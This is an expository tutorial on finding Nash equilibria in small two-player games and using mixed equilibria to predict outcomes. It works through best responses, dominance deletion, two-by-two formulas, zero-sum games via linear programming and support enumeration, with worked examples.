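# Computing Nash equilibria in small two-player games and using mixed equilibria to predict choices

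## Two-player games, mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Examples include a goalkeeper who must dive before seeing where the ball goes and a firm that sets its price on the same morning as its rival. In the simplest games, two players each choose once, at the same time, from a short list of actions. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain if only that player changed strategy. In games this small, Nash equilibria can be calculated exactly, often by hand.

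In some equilibria, each player takes a single action. In others, the players choose between actions with particular probabilities, such as 2/3 for one and 1/3 for the other, so a forecaster can't use the equilibrium to determine which action a player will take.

### A game as two matrices

A two-player game in which each player has finitely many actions can be written as two matrices, so it is called a bimatrix game. If the row player has m actions and the column player has n, both matrices, A and B, have m rows and n columns. The row player chooses a row i and the column player chooses a column j, neither seeing the other's choice. The row player receives aᵢⱼ, the entry of A in that row and column, and the column player receives bᵢⱼ, the corresponding entry of B.

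Textbooks usually print the two matrices on top of each other, with the row player's payoff first. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky, also known as the battle of the sexes. Two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

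A pure strategy is a single action chosen with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, so for the row player it is a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ) of nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The column player's mixed strategy is a similar list y with n entries. The support of a mixed strategy is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability, and a pure strategy is a mixed strategy with one action in its support.

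When the players mix, each faces a gamble, and in the theory a gamble is worth its expected payoff. The row player's expected payoff is x'Ay, the sum of xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ over every cell of the table, and the column player's is x'By.

Suppose the row player chooses Bach with probability 1/4 and the column player chooses Bach with probability 1/3. The row player's expected payoff is easiest to compute from the vector Ay, whose entries are the payoffs to each row against y. Bach earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and Stravinsky earns 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. The expected payoff is the average of these entries, weighted by x: 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/3. For the column player, Bach earns 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 and Stravinsky earns 2 × 3/4 = 3/2, so the expected payoff is 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 3/2 = 13/12.

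### The best-response condition

A best response to y is a strategy x that maximizes x'Ay. A mixed strategy is a best response if and only if every action in its support earns the maximum expected payoff available from any single action. Almost every method for computing equilibria relies on this result, because it means a strategy can be checked against a finite number of actions rather than infinitely many mixed strategies.

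The proof in von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, takes three lines. Write (Ay)ᵢ for the expected payoff of row i against y, and let u be the largest of these numbers. Because the probabilities xᵢ add up to one,

x'Ay = Σᵢ xᵢ(Ay)ᵢ = u − Σᵢ xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ).

No term in the last sum can be negative, so x'Ay is never more than u. It equals u exactly when every term is zero, that is, when (Ay)ᵢ = u for every row i with xᵢ > 0. The same argument works for the column player with B in place of A.

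In the concert example, the row player's two actions both earn 2/3, so any mixture of them is a best response, including the one with probability 1/4 on Bach. The column player's mixture is not a best response, because it puts probability 1/3 on Bach, which earns 1/4, while Stravinsky earns 3/2. Choosing Stravinsky for certain would raise the column player's expected payoff from 13/12 to 3/2.

A player whose best response is a mixed strategy gains nothing by mixing. The expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions in the support, and those payoffs are all equal, so playing any one of the actions for certain would do just as well. Osborne notes that players therefore have no positive reason to choose an equilibrium mixture over the actions it contains. The *other* player's indifference determines the probabilities, and game theorists disagree about how to interpret probabilities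 that no player has a reason to choose.

The condition requires every action in the support to be a best response, but it allows a best response to have probability zero. Osborne gives a three-by-three game in which the row player uses the top, middle and bottom rows with probabilities 3/4, 0 and 1/4, and the column player uses the left, centre and right columns with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The three rows earn 5/3, 4/3 and 5/3, so the middle row is not a best response and the row player leaves it out. All three columns earn 5/2, so the left column is a best response even though the column player never uses it, and the pair is still an equilibrium. Ties of this kind complicate computation, and the standard algorithms are simplest for games without them, called nondegenerate games.

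### Nash equilibrium and what the existence theorem leaves open

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (x, y) in which x is a best response to y and y is a best response to x. The condition above makes a proposed pair easy to check. We compute each action's expected payoff against the other player's strategy and see whether any action in use earns less than the maximum.

Bach or Stravinsky has three equilibria. In two of them, both players go to Bach or both go to Stravinsky, and a player who switched alone would get 0. In the third, the row player chooses Bach with probability 2/3 and the column player chooses it with probability 1/3. The row player's actions then earn 2/3 each, as before. The column player's actions also earn 2/3 each, 1 × 2/3 from Bach and 2 × 1/3 from Stravinsky, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

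Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side of their coin. But if both choose heads with probability 1/2, neither can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) gave a second proof and developed the theory further.

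Both proofs use fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that a certain mapping leaves some point unchanged but don't show how to find that point. Osborne remarks that the result is "of no help in finding equilibria", though it does show that an equilibrium exists.

The theorem also does not establish how many equilibria a game has. Matching pennies has one and the concert game has three. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) points out that if every cell of a game holds the same payoffs, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

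The theorem does not identify which equilibrium people will play, and this is its most awkward gap for prediction. The gap matters less in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because Nash observed that all equilibria there give the players the same expected payoffs. In other games, the payoffs can differ. The three equilibria of the concert game give the two players (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3), so each would rather go with the other to their less favoured concert than play the mixed equilibrium. One of the small games in Nash's 1951 paper has two pure equilibria and a mixed one, and Nash remarks that "empirical tests" showed a tendency toward one of the pure pairs, which the definition of equilibrium does not explain.

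### From a mixed equilibrium to a distribution over outcomes

A mixed equilibrium consists of two separate lists of probabilities, one for each player. A forecaster usually wants something else, the probability of each *pair* of actions. This is the outcome distribution, and it comes from multiplying: the probability of row i together with column j is xᵢyⱼ. For the mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky the result is

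| | Bach (1/3) | Stravinsky (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach (2/3)** | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| **Stravinsky (1/3)** | 1/9 | 2/9 |

The two people end up at different concerts with probability 5/9. The most likely single outcome, with probability 4/9, is that each goes alone to the concert they prefer.

Multiplying the players' probabilities is valid only if the players choose independently, so that an observer who learned one player's action would learn nothing new about the other's. The theory assumes this from the start. Nash stipulated that players act "without collaboration or communication", and *Mixed Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2026) defines expected payoff on the assumption that different players' actions are statistically independent.

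Nachbar shows why independence matters. Suppose the two concert-goers toss a coin they can both see and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They always meet, with probability 1/2 on each of the two matching cells. If each tosses a private coin instead, every cell has probability 1/4 and they miss each other half the time. Each person goes to Bach half the time either way, so the two cases look the same in a record of individual choices. In a two-by-two game, any independent distribution can be described with two numbers, one for each player, whereas an arbitrary distribution over the four cells takes three. If the players can coordinate, a forecast that multiplies their individual probabilities can therefore be wrong about the pair even when those probabilities are correct.

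### What the payoffs have to be

These calculations average payoffs, so the payoffs must be more than a ranking of outcomes. They must be utilities in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the field. With such utilities, a player prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

Nachbar gives an example in which changing the payoffs without changing their order changes the best response. The row player has three actions. The first gives 10 against the left column and 0 against the right, the second gives 0 and 10, and the third gives 4 against either. If the column player mixes evenly, the first two actions average 5, so the third is not a best response. Taking the square root of every payoff keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the first two actions then average about 1.6 and the third gives 2, which makes it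 the only best response. If the original payoffs were in dollars and the square root describes the row player's dislike of risk, the square-root payoffs are the right ones to use.

Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change any best response. Neither does adding a different constant to each column of the row player's matrix, because the row player does not choose the column.

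People may not have utilities of this kind. Osborne describes a well-known choice between $2 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $10 million, an 89 percent chance of $2 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $2 million. But many of the same people choose a 10 percent chance of $10 million over an 11 percent chance of $2 million, and no assignment of utilities can produce both choices. This evidence comes from hypothetical questions, and experiments with ordinary stakes find few such inconsistencies. Game theorists mostly still assume that people have such utilities.

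A more common mistake is to fill the matrices with amounts of money and assume that each player cares only about their own. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, measured how often that assumption holds. They asked 164 subjects in Heidelberg to rank eight pairs of payments, one to themselves and one to a stranger, and only 54.9 percent consistently ranked pairs that paid themselves more above those that paid them less. In one of the games built from these pairs, both players receive €7 if they cooperate and €4 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets €8 and leaves the other with €3. For two selfish players, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If both prefer the €7 pair to getting €8 at the other's expense, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with the same payments. Brunner and colleagues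 could not compute mixed equilibria for these games because that requires the full utility scale, and the subjects gave only rankings.

An error in the payoff matrix carries through to the best responses, the equilibria and the outcome distribution, however careful the computation. It also makes experiments harder to interpret. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argued that when laboratory subjects depart from a predicted equilibrium, their behavior contradicts a joint hypothesis about their preferences, rationality and knowledge, and the experimenter may have assumed the wrong preferences.

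That defence has limits, since subjects sometimes act against their own stated preferences. In the Heidelberg experiment, when one action was worse by a subject's own ranking whatever the opponent did, subjects still chose it about a quarter of the time. Healy (2024) elicited both utilities and beliefs, and found that many people who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma know they will get an outcome they like less.

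The matrices A and B determine exactly which strategy pairs are equilibria of the game, but what a forecaster may conclude from an equilibrium depends on the people playing. Brunner and colleagues cite a theorem of Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that gives one set of sufficient conditions for two-by-two games. If the players know each other's payoffs, know each other to be rational and know what the other expects, then their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. Two strangers choosing a concert may meet none of these conditions, but their game still has the same three equilibria.

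## Pure equilibria, two-by-two games and zero-sum games

The best-response condition makes it easy to check a proposed equilibrium, but a forecaster first has to find one. The forecaster can find pure equilibria by marking the best responses in the payoff table. In a two-by-two game, two short formulas also give the mixed equilibrium. Zero-sum games of any size reduce to linear programs, which are optimization problems that software solves quickly.

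### Marking the table

You can find the pure equilibria by marking the row player's largest payoff in each column and the column player's largest payoff in each row, including any ties. The marked payoffs show each player's best responses, so a cell with both payoffs marked is a pure equilibrium. In any other cell, at least one player would gain by switching.

Wiese, in *Advanced Microeconomics*, applies the technique to a prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the marked payoffs in bold:

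| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 0, **5** |
| **Down** | **5**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

The only equilibrium is down and right, which gives each player 1, although up and left would give each 4. In matching pennies, exactly one player is best responding in each cell, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Marking best responses requires only comparing payoffs, so each player's ranking of the outcomes is enough. The Heidelberg experimenters could therefore find pure equilibria from their subjects' rankings. Osborne shows that every pure equilibrium found this way remains an equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies.

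Finding the largest of m numbers takes m − 1 comparisons, so marking a table with m rows and n columns takes n(m − 1) + m(n − 1) comparisons, which is 4 for a two-by-two game and 180 for a ten-by-ten game.

In a zero-sum game, a pure equilibrium can sometimes be found faster. It is a saddlepoint, an entry of A that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint*, proved that if the matrix may contain ties, any comparison-based method, even a randomized one, needs on the order of n² comparisons for some n-by-n matrices. But a strict saddlepoint, which ties with no other entry in its row or column, can be found with high probability in a number of steps proportional to n.

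Their algorithm discards most of the matrix without reading it. A saddlepoint is the largest entry in its column and the smallest in its row. If every column contains an entry of at least 5, any saddlepoint must be at least 5, so no row with an entry below 5 can contain one. The algorithm samples entries at random to find a threshold that rules out a quarter of the rows, does the same for the columns, and repeats this on what remains. Checking a proposed strict saddlepoint in a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns takes 1,998 comparisons, while marking the whole matrix takes nearly two million. The difference hardly matters for the small games in this field.

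### Deleting dominated actions

A strategy, which may be a mixture, strictly dominates an action if it earns more than that action against everything the opponent can do. In one of Osborne's examples, the row player's top row earns 1 against either column, the middle row earns 4 against the left column and 0 against the right, and the bottom row earns 0 against the left and 3 against the right. Neither the middle row nor the bottom row beats the top row in both columns. However, an even mixture of the two earns 2 against the left column and 3/2 against the right, so it strictly dominates the top row. So does any mixture of the two that puts a probability between 1/4 and 2/3 on the middle row.

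No equilibrium uses a strictly dominated action. The strategy that dominates it gives a higher payoff against each of the opponent's actions, so it also gives a higher expected payoff against any mix of them. Deleting the action therefore removes no equilibrium. It also creates none, because a player who could gain by switching to the deleted action could gain even more by switching to the strategy that dominates it.

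One deletion can make another possible, so the search is worth repeating. Ganzfried (2025) summarizes known results on the running time in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*. Testing an action against each other single action takes time proportional to the size of the table, and testing it against mixtures requires solving a linear program. The order of deletion does not affect the final table as long as the dominance is strict.

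For dominance by single actions, *A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games* (Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1988) showed how to carry out the whole sequence of deletions in time proportional to (m + n)³. For each pair of rows, the method counts the columns that prevent one row from dominating the other, and it updates these counts after each deletion instead of starting again. The paper's definition of dominance allowed ties, but the same method works when ties are not allowed.

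An exercise in Osborne's textbook shows how much a deletion can help:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

For the column player, the right column only weakly dominates the left one, because both give 2 in the top row. Playing middle with probability 1/4 and right with probability 3/4 gives an expected payoff of 9/4 in the top row and 3/2 in the bottom row, compared with 2 and 1 for the left column, so this mixture strictly dominates left. Deleting the left column leaves a two-by-two game in which no cell has two marks, so its equilibrium must be mixed.

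Ties call for more care. A strategy weakly dominates an action if it never earns less and sometimes earns more, and an equilibrium can use a weakly dominated action. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, gives a game with infinitely many equilibria of this kind:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |

Bottom weakly dominates top. (Bottom, left) is an equilibrium, but so is any pair in which the column player chooses right and the row player chooses top with probability at least 1/2. Deleting the top row leaves only (bottom, left). Ganzfried notes that deleting weakly dominated actions never creates a new equilibrium, although the order of deletion can change the result. Deletion is therefore a safe way to find one equilibrium, but it can miss others.

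### Formulas for two-by-two games

Let p be the probability that the row player chooses the first row and q the probability that the column player chooses the first column. In an equilibrium where both players mix, the column player must be indifferent between the two columns:

p b₁₁ + (1 − p) b₂₁ = p b₁₂ + (1 − p) b₂₂.

The row player must be indifferent between the two rows:

q a₁₁ + (1 − q) a₁₂ = q a₂₁ + (1 − q) a₂₂.

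Solving the first equation for p and the second for q gives

p = (b₂₂ − b₂₁) / [(b₁₁ − b₁₂) + (b₂₂ − b₂₁)],

q = (a₂₂ − a₁₂) / [(a₁₁ − a₂₁) + (a₂₂ − a₁₂)].

In the formula for p, b₁₁ − b₁₂ is how much better the first column is than the second for the column player when the row player chooses the first row, and b₂₂ − b₂₁ is how much better the second column is than the first when the row player chooses the second row. If both differences have the same sign, the column player's best action depends on what the row player does, and p lies strictly between 0 and 1.

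If the signs differ, one column strictly dominates the other and no mixture by the row player can make the column player indifferent. The formula then gives a number below 0 or above 1, or has a zero denominator. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the differences are −1 and 1, so the denominator is zero. Raising the column player's payoff for down and right from 1 to 2 gives p = 2, which is not a valid probability. One can instead delete the dominated action and find the other player's best response to the one that remains.

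If exactly one difference is zero, the formula gives 0 or 1, and the game may have other equilibria that the formula misses. For the game with infinitely many equilibria, it gives p = 1/2 and q = 0, which is one end of the range of equilibria.

When p and q both lie strictly between 0 and 1, the game has a mixed equilibrium. If two diagonally opposite cells have both payoffs marked, the game also has two pure equilibria. Otherwise, no cell has both payoffs marked, and the mixed equilibrium is the only one.

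Von Stengel's *Equilibrium Computation in Games* teaches a quicker version called the "difference trick". Each row gets a probability inversely proportional to the gap between the column player's two payoffs in that row. The columns' probabilities are found the same way from the row player's payoffs. In the game left after the deletion exercise, the column player's gaps are 1 in the top row and 2 in the bottom row, so the row player chooses top with probability 2/3. The row player's gaps are both 1, so the column player chooses middle and right with probability 1/2 each.

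### Three worked games

In matching pennies, every gap is 2, so each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Since marking finds no pure equilibrium, this mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium.

In Bach or Stravinsky, marking best responses finds the two pure equilibria. The column player's payoff gaps are 1 and 2 and the row player's are 2 and 1, so in the mixed equilibrium the row player plays (2/3, 1/3) and the column player plays (1/3, 2/3).

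Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, give a short argument that there are no other equilibria. If the row player chooses either concert for certain, the column player's only best response is to choose the same one, so the equilibrium is pure. If the row player mixes, they must be indifferent between the concerts, which requires q = 1/3. The column player is then mixing too and must also be indifferent, which requires p = 2/3.

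The third game comes from Osborne's lecture:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | **1**, 0 | 0, **4** |
| **Bottom** | 0, **1** | **2**, 0 |

No cell has two marks, so there is no pure equilibrium. From top and left, the column player would switch to right. The row player would then switch to bottom, the column player back to left, and the row player back to top. The column player's payoff gaps are 4 and 1, which gives the row player the mix (1/5, 4/5). The row player's payoff gaps are 1 and 2, which gives the column player the mix (2/3, 1/3).

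The row player then has an expected payoff of 2/3 from either action, and the column player has 4/5 from either action. Multiplying the players' probabilities gives the outcome distribution: 2/15 for top and left, 1/15 for top and right, 8/15 for bottom and left, and 4/15 for bottom and right.

Osborne then adds a third row to the table. If the new row gives the row player 0 in both columns, the old mixture is still an equilibrium, with probability zero on the new row. If it gives 1 in both columns, the old mixture is no longer an equilibrium, because the other rows earn only 2/3. Anyone who solves a two-by-two part of a larger table therefore has to check the solution against every action left out.

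### Why a player's own payoffs drop out

In a two-by-two game with a fully mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend only on the *other* player's payoffs. The formula for p contains only entries of B, and the formula for q only entries of A. Each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent, and whether they do depends on the other player's payoffs.

Suppose the row player's payoff for top and left in the third game rises from 1 to 4, and nothing else changes:

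| | Payoff of 1 | Payoff of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the row player chooses top | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Probability that the column player chooses left | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Row player's expected payoff | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Column player's expected payoff | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Probability of top and left | 2/15 | 1/15 |

The top row has become more attractive, but the row player doesn't choose it any more often. Instead, the column player chooses left less often, so the outcome whose payoff to the row player has quadrupled happens half as often. The most likely outcome changes from bottom-left to bottom-right.

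A change by the row player alone could not last as an equilibrium, although most people would expect the row player to choose top more often, and laboratory subjects do respond to their own payoffs. If the column player kept choosing left with probability 2/3, top would earn 8/3 and bottom 2/3, so the row player would always choose top. The column player would then always choose right, and the row player would want to go back to bottom. The column player must choose left with probability 1/3 for neither player to have a reason to change. The equilibrium probabilities are the ones at which behavior could stay the same. Osborne stresses that the theory is not a claim that players choose these probabilities in order to keep each other indifferent.

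The property holds only while both players mix. If the row player's payoff for top and left fell below 0, bottom would strictly dominate top, and the column player would respond with left. The equilibrium would then be bottom and left, so the change in the row player's own payoff would change the row player's action.

### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game B = −A, so a single matrix describes the game. The row player gains aᵢⱼ and the column player loses the same amount. With mixed strategies, opposite rankings of the outcomes are not enough to make a game zero-sum. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that both players may still prefer the middle one of three outcomes to an even gamble between the other two. This can happen when two people who dislike risk bet money against each other, so a bet that is zero-sum in dollars may not be zero-sum in utility.

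A small game from von Stengel's slides shows what mixing can achieve here. The entries are payments to the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 2 |

A row player who always chooses top gets at least 0, while one who always chooses bottom may lose 2. Choosing top with probability 4/5 earns 2/5 on average against either column, so mixing raises the guaranteed expected payoff from 0 to 2/5. A column player who always chooses left may lose 1, and one who always chooses right may lose 2. Choosing left with probability 2/5 limits the expected loss to 2/5 against either row.

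The most the row player can guarantee is therefore exactly the least to which the column player can hold them. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In symbols, the minimax theorem is

maxₓ minᵧ x'Ay = minᵧ maxₓ x'Ay = v,

and the number v is the value of the game. A strategy x that guarantees the row player v is a max-min strategy, and a strategy y that limits the row player to v is a min-max strategy.

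A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Against a given x, some single column is always among the column player's best responses, so the row player only has to guard against n possibilities:

maximize v subject to x₁a₁ⱼ + … + xₘaₘⱼ ≥ v for every column j, with x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The column player's program is

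minimize u subject to aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₙyₙ ≤ u for every row i, with y₁ + … + yₙ = 1 and every yⱼ ≥ 0.

The two programs are duals of each other, so they have equal optimal values by the duality theorem of linear programming, which proves the minimax theorem. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, recounts that George Dantzig explained his first ideas about linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947. Von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that the duality theorem was equivalent to his minimax theorem. Dantzig's 1951 proof that the minimax theorem implies duality had a gap, which von Stengel closes with a more direct argument than earlier repairs.

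Von Stengel's slides also contain a penalty kick, which is small enough to solve by hand. The striker kicks left or right, the goalkeeper dives left, waits or dives right, and the entries are the striker's chances of scoring:

| | Dive left | Wait | Dive right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| **Kick right** | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the striker kicks right with probability r, the three constraints become

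v ≤ 0.5 + 0.5r, v ≤ 0.7 − 0.1r and v ≤ 1 − 0.6r.

The largest possible v for each r is the smallest of the three right-hand sides. It rises with r until r = 1/3, where the first two right-hand sides are equal, and then falls. The striker therefore kicks left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3, and the value of the game is a scoring chance of 2/3.

Against that mix, the striker would score with probability 0.8 if the goalkeeper dived right, so the goalkeeper only dives left or waits. Diving left with probability 1/6 and waiting with probability 5/6 makes the striker indifferent and holds the scoring probability to 2/3. Diving right could not have been eliminated as a dominated action, because it is the best response to a striker who always kicks right.

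Von Stengel presents another, elementary proof of the minimax theorem, published by Loomis in 1946, which uses induction on the size of the payoff matrix A. Let v be the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee, using strategy x, and let u be the lowest expected payoff to which the column player can limit the row player, using strategy y. Then v ≤ u. If every row gives the row player exactly u against y, and every column gives the row player exactly v when she plays x, then x'Ay equals both u and v, so u = v.

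Otherwise some inequality is slack. Suppose row k earns less than u against y; the argument for a column is symmetric. By induction, the game without row k has a value w, and w ≤ v because the row player can ignore row k in the full game. If w were less than u, the column player could shift y slightly toward an optimal strategy for the smaller game. This would bring every remaining row below u, and a small enough shift would keep row k below u too. But u was the lowest bound the column player could achieve, so w can't be less than u. Since w ≤ v ≤ u, all three are equal.

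The two guarantees also explain why every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the same payoffs. In any equilibrium (x, y) with expected payment w, the column player can't lower the payment by switching strategies, so x guarantees the row player at least w. The row player can't raise it by switching, so y holds the row player to at most w. Therefore w is the value of the game, x is a max-min strategy and y is a min-max strategy.

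Conversely, any max-min strategy x and min-max strategy y form an equilibrium, because x guarantees an expected payment of at least v and y keeps it to at most v, so neither player can improve on it alone. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable, meaning that the row player's strategy from one equilibrium and the column player's from another also form an equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, combining the row player's choice from one pure equilibrium with the column player's from the other sends the players to different concerts, where both get 0.

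In a zero-sum game, each player can compute an equilibrium strategy without guessing which equilibrium the other has in mind. The distribution of outcomes may still differ between equilibria. For instance, if two columns of A are identical, the column player can split probability between them in any proportion without changing the value.

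## Finding every equilibrium by testing supports

The two-by-two formulas assume that both players use both of their actions. In a larger game, similar equations give the probabilities once we know which actions each player uses. We don't know that in advance, so support enumeration tries every possible pair of supports. In *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games*, Turocy (2007) observes that most people use this method when they look for equilibria by hand, and credits Dickhaut and Kaplan (1991) with the first published program for it.

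### Solving for one pair of supports

Suppose the row player uses the rows in a set I and the column player uses the columns in a set J, with k actions in each set. Every row in I must earn the same expected payoff u against the column player's mix y:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ = u for every row i in I, where the sum runs over the columns in J.

The probabilities yⱼ must also add up to one, so there are k + 1 linear equations in k + 1 unknowns (the k probabilities and u). A second system of the same size, built from the column player's payoffs, gives the row player's mix x and the column player's payoff v.

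A solution to both systems may still fail to be an equilibrium. Some of the "probabilities" may be negative, or an action outside the supports may pay more than the actions inside them. If neither happens, the pair meets the best-response condition. The whole procedure, as von Stengel sets it out, is short:

```
for k = 1 to min(m, n):
  for each set I of k rows and each set J of k columns:
    solve  Σ a[i,j] y[j] = u for all i in I,   Σ y[j] = 1   (sums over J)
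    solve  Σ b[i,j] x[i] = v for all j in J,   Σ x[i] = 1   (sums over I)
    skip this pair if either system has no unique solution
    skip this pair if any x[i] or y[j] is negative
    skip this pair if a row outside I earns more than u against y
    skip this pair if a column outside J earns more than v against x
    output (x, y)
```

When k = 1, this finds the same equilibria as marking best responses in the table. The procedure considers only supports of equal size, which is enough to find every equilibrium unless the game has certain kinds of ties.

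### A three-by-two game in full

Von Stengel's example has three rows and two columns. The best responses are in bold:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | **3**, **3** | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 2 | 5, **4** |
| **Row 3** | 0, **3** | **6**, 0 |

Of the six pairs of single actions, only row 1 with left has both payoffs marked. Three pairs of larger supports remain to be tested, because the column player must use both columns and the row player can use any two of the three rows.

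When the row player mixes rows 1 and 2, they are indifferent between them if 3y₁ + 3y₂ = 2y₁ + 5y₂, so y = (2/3, 1/3). The column player is indifferent if 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 2x₁ + 4x₂, so x = (2/3, 1/3, 0). Against y, the three rows give payoffs of 3, 3 and 2. The unused row gives the lowest payoff, so (x, y) is an equilibrium.

For *rows 2 and 3*, the row player is indifferent when 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 6y₂, which gives y = (1/3, 2/3). The column player is indifferent when 2x₂ + 3x₃ = 4x₂, which gives x = (0, 3/5, 2/5). Against this y, the payoffs from rows 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 4 and 4. The row player can't gain by switching to row 1, so this is also an equilibrium.

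*Rows 1 and 3* fail as a support for two reasons. They earn the row player the same payoff when 3y₁ + 3y₂ = 6y₂, so y = (1/2, 1/2), but row 2 then earns 7/2 while rows 1 and 3 earn only 3. The column player is indifferent between left and right when 3x₁ + 3x₃ = 2x₁, which together with x₁ + x₃ = 1 gives x₁ = 3/2 and x₃ = −1/2. x₃ is negative because left strictly dominates right when the row player uses only these two rows.

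The game therefore has three equilibria:

| Row player's mix | Column player's mix | Expected payoffs | Probability of row 1 and left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 3, 3 | 1 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 3, 8/3 | 4/9 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | 4, 12/5 | 0 |

The search can skip supports that contain all three rows. The column player's mix has only one free probability, and the value that gives rows 1 and 2 equal payoffs gives row 3 a lower payoff.

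A candidate can also fail only because an unused action has a higher payoff. Knight (2025), in *Nashpy Documentation*, works through a game with two rows and three columns, in which the row player's payoffs are (1, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 0) and the column player's are (1/2, −1, −1/2) and (−1, 3, 2). It has no pure equilibrium. For the first two columns, both players' indifference equations give valid probabilities, with x = (8/11, 3/11), but the third column then gives the column player 2/11, while the first two give 1/11. For the first and third columns, the row player's indifference requires y₁ = −y₃, which is impossible because the two must add up to one. Only the second and third columns give an equilibrium, with x = (2/3, 1/3) and y = (0, 1/3, 2/3).

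### How many pairs there are

Von Stengel's game has nine pairs of equal-sized supports. A game with m rows and n columns has C(m + n, n) − 1 such pairs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

To see why, put all m + n actions in one list and choose any n of them. Let I be the set of chosen rows and J the set of unchosen columns. If I contains k rows, then n − k columns were chosen and k were not, so I and J have the same size. Each pair of equal-sized sets comes from exactly one such choice. Choosing all n columns and no rows makes both sets empty, so we subtract that one choice.

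If the supports could have different sizes, there would be (2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) pairs, because each player's support could be any nonempty set of that player's actions.

| Game | Equal-sized pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3×2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3×3 | 19 | 49 |
| 4×4 | 69 | 225 |
| 10×10 | 184,755 | 1,046,529 |
| 20×20 | about 138 billion | about 1.1 trillion |

In larger games, giving each player one more action nearly quadruples the number of pairs of equal-sized supports. A person can work through a three-by-three game in an afternoon and a computer can easily handle ten by ten, but twenty by twenty is too large for a plain search. QuantEcon's *Computing Nash Equilibria*, part of the manual for an open-source economics package, recommends support enumeration only for small games. Vertex enumeration is a faster way to find every equilibrium.

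Knowing something about the game can greatly reduce the number of supports to test. Turocy describes an experiment on sharing the cost of a congested resource, in which four players each chose among 21 levels of demand. Because of the shape of the payoffs, a player could randomize only between two neighbouring levels. This reduced the possible supports per player from more than two million to 20 mixed ones.

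### Searching small and balanced supports first

Someone who needs only one equilibrium can stop at the first, so the order of the search matters. In *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) start with pairs whose two supports are the same size, testing the smallest first. They do so because theoretical work on games with random payoffs found that pairs of unequal size contain no equilibrium, and that a particular pair is less likely to contain one the larger it is.

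Their method also avoids solving equations for pairs of supports that dominance rules out. It first fixes the row player's support and discards every column that gives the column player a lower payoff than some other column in all of those rows. If a row in that support is then worse for the row player than another row in every remaining column, the method rejects the support and tries the next one. Otherwise, it goes through the column player's supports, repeats the dominance test for each, and solves for probabilities only if the pair passes.

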